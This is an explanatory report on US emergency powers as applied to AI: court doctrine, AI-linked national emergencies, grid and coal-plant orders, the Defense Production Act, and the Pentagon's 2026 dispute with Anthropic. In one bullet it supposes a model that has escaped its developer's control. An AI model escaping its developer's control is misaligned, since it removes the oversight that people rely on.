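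Other provisions limit some of the government's powers and expand others. The bill would bar the government from using the DPA to acquire 15 percent or more of a company, after the Pentagon used the act in 2025 to buy $400 million of stock in MP Materials, a rare earths miner. But it would also let the administration waive "relevant regulations" to speed up purchases of critical technologies, and it does not define which regulations are relevant. It would move many decisions from the president to the Treasury secretary, the budget director and other officials, nearly all of whom the president can fire.

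### What courts review

The leading case on emergency power is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War and hours before a nationwide steel strike, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. He argued that a halt in production would endanger American troops. Eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled against him by six to three. He returned the mills at once, and the strike that followed lasted 53 days.

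Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court held that a president's power to act must come from a statute or from the Constitution, and that Truman's order rested on neither. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labor disputes and decided against it.

Judges now rely more on the separate opinion by Jackson, who sorted presidential actions by what Congress had done:

- *Congress has authorized the action.* The president's power is at its greatest, and a court will usually uphold its use. A priority order for AI chips under the DPA would normally fall here.
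- *Congress has neither authorized nor forbidden it.* Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the result depends on circumstances. An order to stop a training run after a model had escaped its developer's control might fall here.
- *Congress has opposed it, openly or by implication.* The president's power is at its lowest, and the order survives only if the Constitution gives the matter to the president alone. Jackson put the steel seizure here.

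A president who seized a data center without relying on a statute would fall somewhere between the last two categories, because Congress let the DPA's requisition power lapse, which is not quite the same as forbidding its use.

In January 1981 President Carter secured the release of American hostages in Iran partly by agreeing to end lawsuits against Iran in American courts. That July, in *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, the Supreme Court found that no statute specifically allowed a president to suspend those claims, but it upheld the suspension, mainly because Congress had long accepted similar settlements. If Congress doesn't object to one use of a power, its silence can strengthen the legal case for later uses.

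In February 2026, by contrast, the Supreme Court ruled six to three against the IEEPA tariffs in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. Justices Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh dissented. Kavanaugh argued that tariffs are a traditional way to "regulate" imports. He pointed out that President Nixon imposed an import surcharge in 1971, and that an appeals court upheld it under similar words in the Trading with the Enemy Act before Congress reused those words in IEEPA.

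At the oral argument in November 2025, Justice Neil Gorsuch worried that Congress could not take back a power it had given the president, because any president would veto the attempt. He called this a "one-way ratchet." The government's lawyer answered that Congress had ended the Covid-19 emergency, but President Biden signed that measure, so the example does not answer Gorsuch's concern about a veto.

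Trump's response to the ruling was a partial return of power. He ended the IEEPA tariffs that day but left the underlying emergencies in force. He also imposed a new 10 percent tariff on imports from nearly every country, with many exceptions, under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. Section 122 limits such a tariff to 15 percent, and to 150 days unless Congress extends it. He had claimed that IEEPA limited neither the rate nor the duration.

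Courts almost never decide whether a declared emergency is real, and the justices did not decide whether the trade deficit or fentanyl smuggling was one. When a company challenged Reagan's emergency over Nicaragua, a federal trial judge treated whether the threat existed as a political question for the elected branches. An appeals court added in 1987 that the emergency did not lapse just because Congress had skipped its six-monthly reviews. In the border wall lawsuits, too, the judges who ruled against Trump relied on limits in spending and construction laws and did not decide whether there was an emergency at the border.

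Judges have reasons to be reluctant to limit emergency powers. They have no intelligence service, and a wrong guess about a foreign threat could do great harm. A claim that China is about to overtake the United States in AI would be especially hard to test in court, because even experts with access to the secret evidence would disagree about it.

One court has suggested that judges can review whether an emergency measure addresses the declared threat without rejecting the threat itself. IEEPA says a president may use its powers only to "deal with" the declared threat. In May 2025 the Court of International Trade, which hears customs cases, ruled that the tariffs over drug smuggling did not deal with smuggling and only put pressure on other governments. Higher courts decided the case on other grounds, so the idea remains largely untested. In an AI case, a judge could use it to accept that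 Chinese AI is a threat and still ask how controlling an American developer's sales at home would deal with that threat.

How quickly courts act matters as much as the legal doctrine they apply. The Supreme Court ended Truman's seizure of the steel mills within two months, but importers had paid more than $100 billion in tariffs by the time it ruled in their case. In July 2019 the Court let construction of the border wall continue while lawsuits went on, and Biden took office before it reached a final decision. Importers can get their money back, but a developer that lost its computing power for a year during an AI race could win its case and never recover its position. A developer that sued early and persuaded a judge to block the order temporarily would be much better protected, as Anthropic's dispute with the government in 2026 suggests.

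### Making emergencies expire

An emergency can now continue if Congress does nothing. The reform with the most support would end it after a short period, usually 30 days, unless both houses voted to approve it, and would require another vote for each yearly renewal. Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, proposed this in the ARTICLE ONE Act of 2019, and a Senate committee approved a version 12 to 2. Committees in both houses approved similar bills in 2024, again by large margins, but Congress has not enacted any of them. Ackerman's plan, by contrast, would require larger majorities as time passes.

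Today a president needs only 34 senators to keep an emergency going, but would need a majority in each house if emergencies expired automatically. If everyone had voted the same way under that rule, the border wall emergency would have ended within weeks, because the House opposed it by 63 votes. The Senate would have ended the emergency behind the Canadian tariffs in the spring of 2025. The worldwide tariffs might have survived at first, since the vice president could have broken the 49–49 Senate tie.

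Critics object that a rule like this could hamper the response to a real crisis. It would not delay the first response, because the president could use the full powers for 30 days without anyone's approval, which is long enough to secure stolen model weights or cut power to a data center. The greater danger is that the powers would later expire while the threat persists, because Congress is deadlocked. Congress let the Defense Production Act lapse in 2025 even though nearly everyone wanted to keep it.

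Supporters reply that most of these bills guarantee a quick vote on the emergency alone, which the DPA did not get in 2025. This is a good answer as long as the guarantee holds, but each house controls its own rules, as the dispute over the tariff clock showed. Leaders who wanted an emergency to end could block a vote to approve it, just as they have blocked votes to end one.

A president might also find another law to use. Michigan already had a version of automatic expiry when the pandemic began. A 1976 state law let the governor declare an emergency for 28 days, after which the legislature had to approve any extension. At the end of April 2020 the legislature refused. Governor Gretchen Whitmer declared a new emergency the same day, relying partly on a 1945 law with no time limit, and governed under it for five months. In October the state's supreme court held unanimously that the 1976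 law had not allowed her to continue without the legislature's approval, and by four to three that the 1945 law was unconstitutional.

The Michigan limit eventually worked, but only because a court enforced it, and critics of the ruling could fairly say that it removed the governor's powers as infections were rising again. A similar federal limit would leave a president with many more alternatives. Most of the proposed bills exempt IEEPA sanctions, which account for nearly all the emergencies in force. The bills also share the main gap in Ackerman's plan, so a president who lost a vote on an AI emergency could still give government chip orders priority and keep old coal plants running.

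Congress could close part of this gap by putting a time limit on each power as well as on the declaration, as H.R. 7688 does for control of civilian markets. But frequent votes can become a formality. If Congress had to approve dozens of sanctions emergencies every year, it would probably put them all in one bill, and a disputed emergency over AI could pass with them.

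## National emergencies declared partly because of AI

Since 2023, presidents have declared three national emergencies partly because of AI or its demand for electricity. They concerned American investment in Chinese technology, the energy supply, and foreign equipment in the power grid. The Energy Department has also used section 202(c), which requires no declaration, to keep old power plants open, partly because data centers need the power.

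### The 2023 emergency on investment in China

On August 9, 2023, President Biden declared a national emergency over the progress of "countries of concern" in technologies that could strengthen their armed forces, intelligence services and surveillance. The order's annex listed only China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The order covered AI, advanced chips and quantum technology. Biden argued that these would help China design weapons and break codes, and that American investors gave Chinese companies contacts and management advice as well as money. This is the only one of the three emergencies in which the declared threat is a rival's AI.

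Biden relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), and the Treasury Department's rules took effect in January 2025. Americans may not invest in a Chinese company that develops an AI system trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, or 10^24 if the training data is mainly biological sequences. They must report investments in Chinese companies that develop systems trained with more than 10^23. Outside researchers estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations.

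Two weeks before the declaration, the Senate voted 91 to 6 to make investors report such deals, but Congress dropped the provision from that year's defense bill. In December 2025, Congress put the restrictions into permanent law. The law also covers hypersonic weapons and high-performance computing, and adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The Treasury has until March 2027 to write new rules. Until then, its existing rules rest on the 2023 emergency, which Biden renewed in 2024 and Trump in 2025.

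Congress placed the new law in the Defense Production Act (DPA) as Title VIII. The DPA's sunset clause names only Titles I, III and VII, so the investment restrictions appear to have no end date.

An emergency power therefore became permanent, and broader, in 28 months. Higgs would count this as residual power, but the case fits Posner and Vermeule's view at least as well. Large majorities wanted some version of the restriction before Biden declared the emergency, and Congress later kept it through ordinary legislation, as it did with atomic energy in 1946. The emergency may mainly have brought forward a law that Congress would have passed anyway.

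### The energy emergency and the grid order

Trump declared a national emergency over energy on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. He called the country's insufficient energy production an "unusual and extraordinary threat", a phrase from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), although he did not invoke that law. He referred only to the power that "the next generation of technology" would need and did not name AI. The next day, at the White House launch of Stargate, an AI data center venture led by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle, he promised to use emergency declarations to help the companies get electricity.

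The declaration defines energy to include oil, gas, coal, uranium and hydropower, but not wind or solar. If Trump's main worry had been electricity for AI, he would have had little reason to leave out solar plants, which are among the quickest to build. His supporters can answer that data centers also need power at night, but batteries can supply some of it.

Trump told agencies to use any emergency authority they had to speed up energy projects. The Interior Department set a 28-day limit on environmental reviews that could previously take a year or more. In May 2025, after an 11-day review, it approved the first project under the new procedure, a uranium mine in Utah.

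In April 2025 Trump signed a separate order on grid reliability. It declared no new emergency, but this time he named AI data centers, along with new factories, as causes of an "unprecedented surge in electricity demand". He told the Energy Department to identify regions with too little spare capacity and to use section 202(c) to keep the power plants those regions needed from closing. In May 2026, the department was still citing the January 2025 declaration, which had passed its first anniversary. Ending that declaration would not end the orders keeping plants open, because they do not depend on it.

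### Seven orders for one coal plant

Consumers Energy, the main owner of the 1,420-megawatt J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan, had planned since 2021 to close it on May 31, 2025. State and federal regulators had already found that neither the company's customers nor the grid needed the plant, according to *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026). The company had also bought a 1,200-megawatt gas plant. But on May 23, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered that Campbell stay open, and he has renewed the order six times.

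| Order | Issued | In force until | Reasons and events |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | May 23, 2025 | August 21, 2025 | Risk of shortages that summer |
| Second | August 20, 2025 | November 19, 2025 | AI data centers and later shortages added |
| Third | November 18, 2025 | February 17, 2026 | Risk of shortages all year round |
| Fourth | February 2026 | May 18, 2026 | Much the same reasons, according to opponents |
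| Fifth | May 18, 2026 | August 16, 2026 | A January storm added; AI cited again |
| Sixth | August 14, 2026 | November 14, 2026 | An appeals court set aside the first order four weeks later |
| Seventh | November 13, 2026 | February 12, 2027 | Winter storms |

AI became part of the justification in late summer 2025. In the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-25-7* (2025), the second of the series, Wright restated four reasons for the first order: a forecast of tight supply that summer, the closure of other Michigan plants, the loss of Campbell itself, and the results of an auction for generating capacity. He then added a longer-term case, quoting Trump on data centers and noting that Consumers had agreed to supply one that would need a gigawatt. He also cited a survey by the regional grid operator, MISO, and its member states. The survey projected a shortfall of 1.4 gigawatts in the summer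 of 2027, growing to 8.2 gigawatts by 2030, but a possible surplus in 2026.

Some of the evidence about AI was poor. Wright noted that more than twenty AI companies operate in Michigan, citing a website's list of the top 21. An AI company with offices in Michigan may run its models in another state, so the list doesn't show demand on the local grid. He cited the same list nine months later in the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-22*, and a footnote shows that his staff had last looked at it in August 2025. This lends some support to a complaint by the Public Interest Organizations, a group of opponents, that the fourth order largely repeated the earlier ones.

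Wright had better evidence that the region's supply was tight. From mid-June to mid-August 2025, MISO issued alerts for its central region on more than half of the days. During a storm in January 2026, it declared an energy emergency at the second of three levels. The organization that sets reliability standards for the North American grid found a high risk of shortfalls there over the next five years, because of new data centers and the closure of older plants. Blackouts can also kill people. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-06*, from January 2026, notes that hundreds of people died when the power failed in Texas in February 2021.

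Wright also argued that a closed coal plant is hard to reopen. Heating and cooling an old boiler can cause failures that take a month or two to repair, and the workers and permits may be gone. If he is right, a government could not reopen a plant quickly enough to respond to a blackout.

Opponents reply that Campbell's heavy use does not prove the region needed it, since a grid operator will run an available plant when its power is cheap enough. Olson, Sercy and Norris (2026) report in *Niskanen Center files amicus brief in federal suit over DOE's intervention* that Paul Joskow and Richard Schmalensee, two MIT professors who study electricity markets, joined a brief calling the first order unnecessary.

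Estimates of the cost differ because some are net of what the plant earns. Earthjustice, which represents opponents of the orders, cites the owner's figure of more than $600,000 a day. That comes to about $320 million from the planned closing date to mid-November 2026, which is consistent with the more than $300 million the owner says it has spent, according to *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026). But at a court hearing in May 2026, the owner's lawyer put the net cost so far at $43 million, Inside Climate News reported. Michigan's estimate was much higher.

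Federal regulators approved the owner's plan for sharing out these costs in FERC's *Order on Complaint* (2025). Danis (2026) writes in *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* that electricity customers across the Midwest will pay even if a court overturns the orders. According to Higgs, governments prefer commands to taxes because the cost of commands is hidden, and a small addition to millions of electricity bills is a good example of such a cost.

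On September 11, 2026, three judges of the federal appeals court in Washington unanimously set aside the first order, rejecting the government's argument that it alone decides what counts as an emergency. They wrote that the department's reading "invites frequent federal interventions that are unsupported by the statute" (quoted in Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*). They found that the department had not shown an immediate or unforeseen threat, according to *Michigan Coal Ruling Limits Federal Emergency Power* (Greene, 2026).

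Judges rarely go that far with a national emergency, but section 202(c) gave them a list of qualifying conditions to apply. The ruling also bears on AI, because demand from data centers may be large but still foreseeable years ahead, and under the judges' reasoning, ordinary planning should handle a foreseeable shortage.

The plant stayed open despite the ruling, which came almost 13 months after the first order had expired. In November Wright issued the seventh order, this time citing winter storms, as Dwyer (2026) reported in *New federal order keeping Michigan coal plant open cites winter storms*. The department has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The judges set aside only the original order and did not tell anyone to close the plant, so Bridge Michigan's *Defying court order, Trump admin again forces Michigan coal plant to stay* (2026) seems to overstate the case in treating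 the new order as defiance of the court. But Wright did repeat an action whose legal basis the judges had just rejected.

The slow pace of court review matters more than the department's defiance, because each order lasts about 90 days and the ruling on the first came almost 16 months after Wright issued it. The government can lose every case and still keep the plant running unless a court suspends an order early or the department accepts a ruling as binding on later orders.

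Campbell is one of several plants under orders of this kind. POWER (2026), a trade magazine, counted six in March 2026, with a combined capacity of about 4.4 gigawatts. A seventh, in Florida, came under one in June.

The department has also issued many short orders under section 202(c), which should reassure critics of emergency powers. The Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) lists orders that grid operators or utilities had requested, usually to run plants harder for a few days. One in June lasted about 30 hours. Another, in May, let PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, call on backup generators at data centers for three days, so AI companies, which can contribute to a shortage, can also be asked to relieve one. Most of these orders expired without renewal, as Posner and Vermeule would predict. A utility that needs extra power for a heat wave has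 no reason to want the order afterwards, but a government trying to keep coal plants open has a reason to renew its orders every 90 days.

### The bulk-power emergency of August 2026

The newest of the three emergencies concerns foreign equipment in the bulk-power system, the large power plants and high-voltage lines that feed local networks. Trump declared it on August 26, 2026, in the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026). The order is numbered 14421 in the Federal Register but 14420 on the White House website. The Federal Register's staff assign the numbers, so 14421 is probably right.

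In the order, Trump warned that a foreign manufacturer might build hidden remote access into a transformer or a battery, and that a trade dispute might cut off supplies that American utilities depend on. He gave AI as a reason why either would now do more damage, writing that the growth of "advanced manufacturing, data centers, artificial intelligence, and defense production" had made the country more dependent on reliable electricity. He did not name China or claim that it was close to overtaking the United States in AI.

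China is the main target. The order applies to suppliers tied to countries under US arms embargoes. Martin (2026) counts 24 such countries in *Trump Bans More Power Equipment*, but few of the others sell much to the American power industry. The energy secretary can add other countries or companies.

The order Trump signed bans a purchase only after the energy secretary makes two findings. The first is that the equipment, or its software or maintenance, comes from a supplier tied to a covered country. The second is that the deal creates a serious risk of sabotage or disruption, or some other unacceptable risk to national security. The ban then applies to any such deal begun since August 26, even if the buyer already had a contract or a permit. The secretary may also license particular deals or publish a list of approved suppliers.

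After similar findings, the secretary can also order a utility to monitor, disconnect or remove equipment already in use, although he must first consider whether that would make the electricity supply less reliable and whether replacements exist. The law firm Pillsbury advises that the order may cover even equipment on a customer's side of the electricity meter. The order lists batteries and backup generators, so it could affect some data centers.

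In September the Energy Department asked for comments by October 9 on how to treat equipment already installed, according to Ampyx Cyber's *EO 14421 RFI* (2026). The department's rules are due by December 24. Trabish's *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality* (2026) reports that companies support making the grid more secure but object to restrictions based on where equipment comes from instead of what it can do.

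Hackers linked to Russia cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine in December 2015. In 2024, American agencies warned that a Chinese group called Volt Typhoon had broken into the networks of energy and water companies, apparently to prepare for sabotage in a future conflict. The group got in largely through poorly secured routers and stolen passwords, so a ban on Chinese transformers would not have kept it out.

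The order may also make another emergency worse. Wright cited a shortage of large transformers as one reason Michigan could not quickly replace Campbell. Barring Chinese suppliers could lengthen the wait for transformers and batteries, including those that new data centers need. A generous list of approved suppliers would reduce this problem.

Trump had declared a similar emergency in May 2020 over grid equipment from foreign adversaries, with a ban that took effect immediately. It was unclear what the ban covered, and the government never fully carried it out. Biden suspended the order in January 2021, and the emergency later lapsed.

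By a simple count, the government gave that power back in full. But IEEPA remained available, so Trump could take the power up again five years later without asking Congress, and Pillsbury considers the new version materially broader. According to Martin, the first order also led some investors and lenders to make developers promise to pay for replacing any equipment the government later judged a threat, and many financing documents still contain those promises.

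### Whether AI was the cause

AI may be driving these measures. The Energy Department's July 2025 study, which Trump had ordered that April, attributed about half of the expected growth in peak demand by 2030 to data centers. The January 2026 order for PJM explicitly cites Trump's AI plan "for Winning the Race" in support of emergency measures on the grid. Martin reports that the administration is considering a further ban on Chinese equipment inside data centers.

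AI may instead have given officials a new argument for things they already wanted to do, and the history of the coal orders fits this reading better. In 2018, when few people outside the industry were worried about electricity for AI, officials in the first Trump administration drafted a plan to keep struggling coal and nuclear plants open using section 202(c) and the DPA. The administration never carried it out. On the day he signed the grid order in April 2025, Trump signed another order to revive what he called the "beautiful clean coal industry". When the department renewed the Campbell order in May 2026, it credited Trump with the survival of coal plants across the country, according to Electric Energy Online (2026).

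The reasons for keeping the Campbell coal plant open have also changed with the seasons. Wright could fairly answer that a grid short of capacity is at risk from heat in July and from storms in January. But a department looking for the cheapest way through a shortage would presumably have chosen another option at least once.

AI does not explain every use of energy powers. Several of Trump's 2026 determinations under the Defense Production Act to fund energy projects cite the war in Iran or fuel prices instead. The money helps the grid and may help data centers, but that alone does not make AI the reason for the funding.

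AI was a main cause of Biden's investment emergency and mostly an additional reason for the others. Without concern about AI and the chips it runs on, the investment emergency would have covered little except quantum technology. Trump would probably have acted on grid equipment and coal plants without AI, since he had already done so for grid equipment in 2020 and his officials had tried to save coal plants in 2018. It is less clear whether he would have declared the energy emergency without AI, though oil and gas drilling had been central to his campaign.

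Even when AI is only an additional reason for an emergency power, it can affect how long the power lasts. Wright's original case for the Campbell order would have stopped applying after the summer of 2025. Demand from data centers will probably keep growing for years, and citing it let him describe the emergency as continuing "both in the near and long term". Higgs's account of crises assumes that officials bring out old plans when people are frightened. Here the fear was modest, and AI served mainly as a reason with no obvious end date.

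This record is too short to show that governments keep the emergency powers they gain. The energy emergency is less than two years old, the bulk-power emergency is barely three months old, and the president who declared both is still in office. Only the investment power has moved from an emergency declaration into statute. Only the 2020 grid order lasted into a new administration and ended there, and Trump has since revived it. The Campbell orders could provide a clearer test within a few years, if the Midwest builds enough new capacity to supply its data centers and the department still finds an emergency every 90 days.

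## The Defense Production Act and AI developers, 2023 to 2026

National emergencies and orders to power plants have affected AI developers mostly through their investors and electricity supply. The government can also use the Defense Production Act (DPA) on developers directly. President Biden used it from 2023 to require them to report on their largest models. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic, which would not let the Pentagon use its Claude models for two purposes. He then used other laws to shut the company out.

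### The 2023 reporting rule

Biden's executive order on AI, signed on October 30, 2023, relied on the information powers in Title VII of the act. It told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company training or planning to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, which might help someone design a pathogen, the threshold was 10^23. Companies had to describe their training runs, how they protected the model's weights from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get dangerous behavior out of a model.

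GPT-4 had taken about a fifth of 10^26 operations, so Biden was aiming mainly at models that nobody had trained yet.

Companies also had to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations a second. Nvidia's H100, the chip most developers wanted that year, can perform roughly 10^15, so a cluster of this size needed about 100,000 of them in one data center. At full theoretical speed, it would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under 12 days. Large training runs reach perhaps 40 percent of that speed, so they would need about a month. The government would therefore often know where a company could train a reportable model before training began.

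The White House announced in January 2024 that it had used the DPA to compel these reports. That September the Commerce Department proposed a regulation requiring them every three months and estimated that no more than 15 companies would have to report. The regulation never took effect.

Critics, many of them Republicans, objected that Congress passed the DPA to secure supplies, not to regulate products. Biden had placed no orders with the developers and offered them no money. He wanted to know whether their models were dangerous, as a safety regulator would. The critics argued that if the act allowed this, a president could demand safety reports on nearly anything the military buys, from trucks to painkillers.

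Biden's defenders could point to the text of the Defense Production Act, which lets a president collect information to study whether American industry can support the national defense. The Commerce Department has surveyed industries this way for decades, and a military that depends on AI needs to know whether it is reliable and whether a rival could steal it. The order also did not require a license. A developer whose model failed a test had to report the failure but could still release the model. No court ever decided whether the Act allowed the order's reporting requirements, but this defense seems good for a single survey and weaker for open-ended reports on safety tests, which look more like supervision than study.

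Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, as the Republican platform had promised. The power ended because the other party won an election, not because the danger had passed; the models had become more capable since 2023. The power also had few organized defenders, since the companies that had to file the reports gained little from them.

The government fully gave up this use of the DPA, but Congress left the power to demand information in the statute, and another president could require the reports again with a new order. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues that Biden's order made it harder for a developer to claim that the act does not cover AI at all. The order is a weak precedent for anything beyond reports, because no court approved it. Congress has renewed the act three times since the revocation without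 forbidding such reports, though each renewal was part of a much larger bill.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, on looser terms than ordinary customers. The terms allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets without a person deciding. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists as undisputed that, while those limits were in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

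That fall the two sides began discussing a new Pentagon platform for AI. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, ordered that every contract for AI services allow any lawful use.

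The Pentagon grew more suspicious of Anthropic after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Press reports in the court record said Anthropic had raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about Claude's part in the operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, took this as a reason to doubt that the company's software would keep working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

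Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would formally designate it a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers national security. Alternatively, he might invoke the DPA to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

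Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

Even so, the government did not want to stop using Claude immediately. Hegseth wrote that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, and Trump threatened to use the "Full Power of the Presidency" if the company was unhelpful during the transition. Trump did not say which law he would use, and he never had to, because Anthropic had already offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers.

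The formal determination followed on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and told him, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received notice of the designation the same day.

### What Title I could have compelled

Rozenshtein published his analysis the day after the meeting, while the threat was still pending. He inferred from press reports that Hegseth probably had Title I in mind. The strength of the government's case would depend on what it demanded.

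The government could require Anthropic to fill its orders for the existing version of Claude before other customers' orders. This is the routine use of Title I, which already covers software, and neither side disputed that use.

The government could demand a contract for the same model without Anthropic's limits on use. The government would call this the same product on new terms, while Anthropic would call it a product it doesn't sell to anyone. Even if the limits count as regular terms of sale, which would give Anthropic a ground for refusing the order, the Commerce Department can override that ground. The act also lets a president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary, and Rozenshtein thinks this broad wording favors the government.

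The government could order Anthropic to train a version of Claude without its built-in refusals. Rozenshtein finds this much harder to justify, because a retrained model looks like a new product. Agencies including the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) have claimed that the act lets the government force companies to accept contracts for things they do not normally make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest court, responds that if Congress meant to grant that power, it should have said so clearly. The government's best reply is that the act defines "services" to include developing critical technology.

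The nearest precedent for forced retraining is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple help unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused to order this, finding that the FBI wanted a power Congress had chosen not to give. But the FBI relied on a general law about court orders, whereas the DPA expressly allows compulsion. Forced retraining would also raise a free speech question that no court has settled: whether a developer expresses its own values when it decides what a model will refuse to do.

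Rozenshtein expects courts to be more skeptical the further a demand is from an ordinary priority order, and he cites the Supreme Court's tariff ruling in support. That ruling helps developers less than he suggests, because only three justices concluded that a president needs especially clear permission to claim vast economic powers. He later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court, but his analysis of the contract terms was hardly slanted in its favor.

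He also corrects the common claim, repeated by The Conference Board, that no president has used the allocation power since the Cold War. Both the Trump and Biden administrations used Title I's broader powers to redirect medical supplies during the pandemic. In April 2020, FEMA used allocation to keep masks and gloves in the country. A president who wanted to allocate AI services would have that recent example to cite, though FEMA's order was much less intrusive than an order to retrain a model would be.

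The Pentagon actually demanded a change to its contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or enforce the contract's limits by technical means, so a DPA order removing those limits would have changed the Pentagon's legal position but not the model. But Claude's training can also make it refuse a task. If a refusal had interfered with a mission, the Pentagon might soon have wanted Claude retrained, which is the demand Rozenshtein thinks the act supports least.

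### Who decides how the military uses AI

The government's argument is about accountability. Voters choose the president, the Senate confirms the defense secretary, and Congress and the courts limit what both may do. On this view, a contract for "all lawful uses" keeps those limits and removes only the ones added by an unelected company. AFPI, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, argues that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but may not become embedded in military systems and then keep a private veto over lawful operations.

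Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. A commander under missile attack may not have time to call. If every AI supplier set its own limits, the armed forces would also have to plan around several company policies, any of which might change with the next contract. Even someone who shares Anthropic's view of autonomous weapons can accept these concerns, because the next company's views might be worse.

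Anthropic replied that it was not trying to run military operations. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions on its own, and that a mistake could be grave. He also wrote that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that "existing law was not written to address", so a promise to stay within the law would protect Americans less than it seems to. The Pentagon had already worked under both limits for about two years.

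Both sides and Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in California, agreed that the Pentagon could buy its AI from someone else. The argument from accountability is therefore a good reason for the Pentagon to end a contract it dislikes, but a much weaker reason to stop a company that makes army boots from using Claude for its payroll. It could justify a DPA order only if the military could not get what it needed elsewhere, and Hegseth said it could.

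Rozenshtein thinks Congress should write the rules for military AI. This also follows from the government's own premise, since a statute on autonomous weapons would come from elected officials and bind both the Pentagon and its suppliers.

### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic a risk under two laws that use similar names for the risk but define it differently. Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts.

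| | Section 3252 (military procurement) | Section 4713 (a 2018 law on federal technology purchases) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology that agencies use |
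| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Judge Lin set it aside on August 27, 2026 | The court upheld it, 2–1, on September 25, 2026 |

Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. On March 26, Lin blocked the Section 3252 designation, Trump's directive to the agencies, and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. Her order did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from changing suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed, but the parties later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

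On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while it considered the case, but agreed to hear the case quickly. Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchases of AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Posner and Vermeule recommend this kind of deference in wartime.

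Anthropic sued within days of the formal designations and got a temporary block in one court but not in the other. It had told Lin that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. The government pointed out that the company's revenue grew that spring, but most of the measures were blocked by then, so the growth is weak evidence of how much harm they would have done.

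### Why Anthropic won in California

Lin found that the government's whole rationale came from a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. Undisputed evidence showed that the company could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the Pentagon tested each new version first. By the summer the government had stopped defending the warning. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic.

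She held that this did not make Anthropic an "adversary" that might "subvert" a military system. Congress wrote Section 3252 to address hidden sabotage, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Hegseth also had to consider less intrusive measures, but she found only boilerplate statements that none would be sufficient. The government conceded that no statute allowed the ban on commercial dealings between Anthropic and military contractors.

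Lin also ruled for Anthropic on constitutional grounds. The government had given the company no chance to answer the accusation before acting, and she found that officials were punishing it for criticizing them in public. Michael's memo had complained that Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin rejected a separate claim that Trump's directive violated the separation of powers. Gellis and Masnick report in *supply chain risk* that she made her order against the government's actions permanent.

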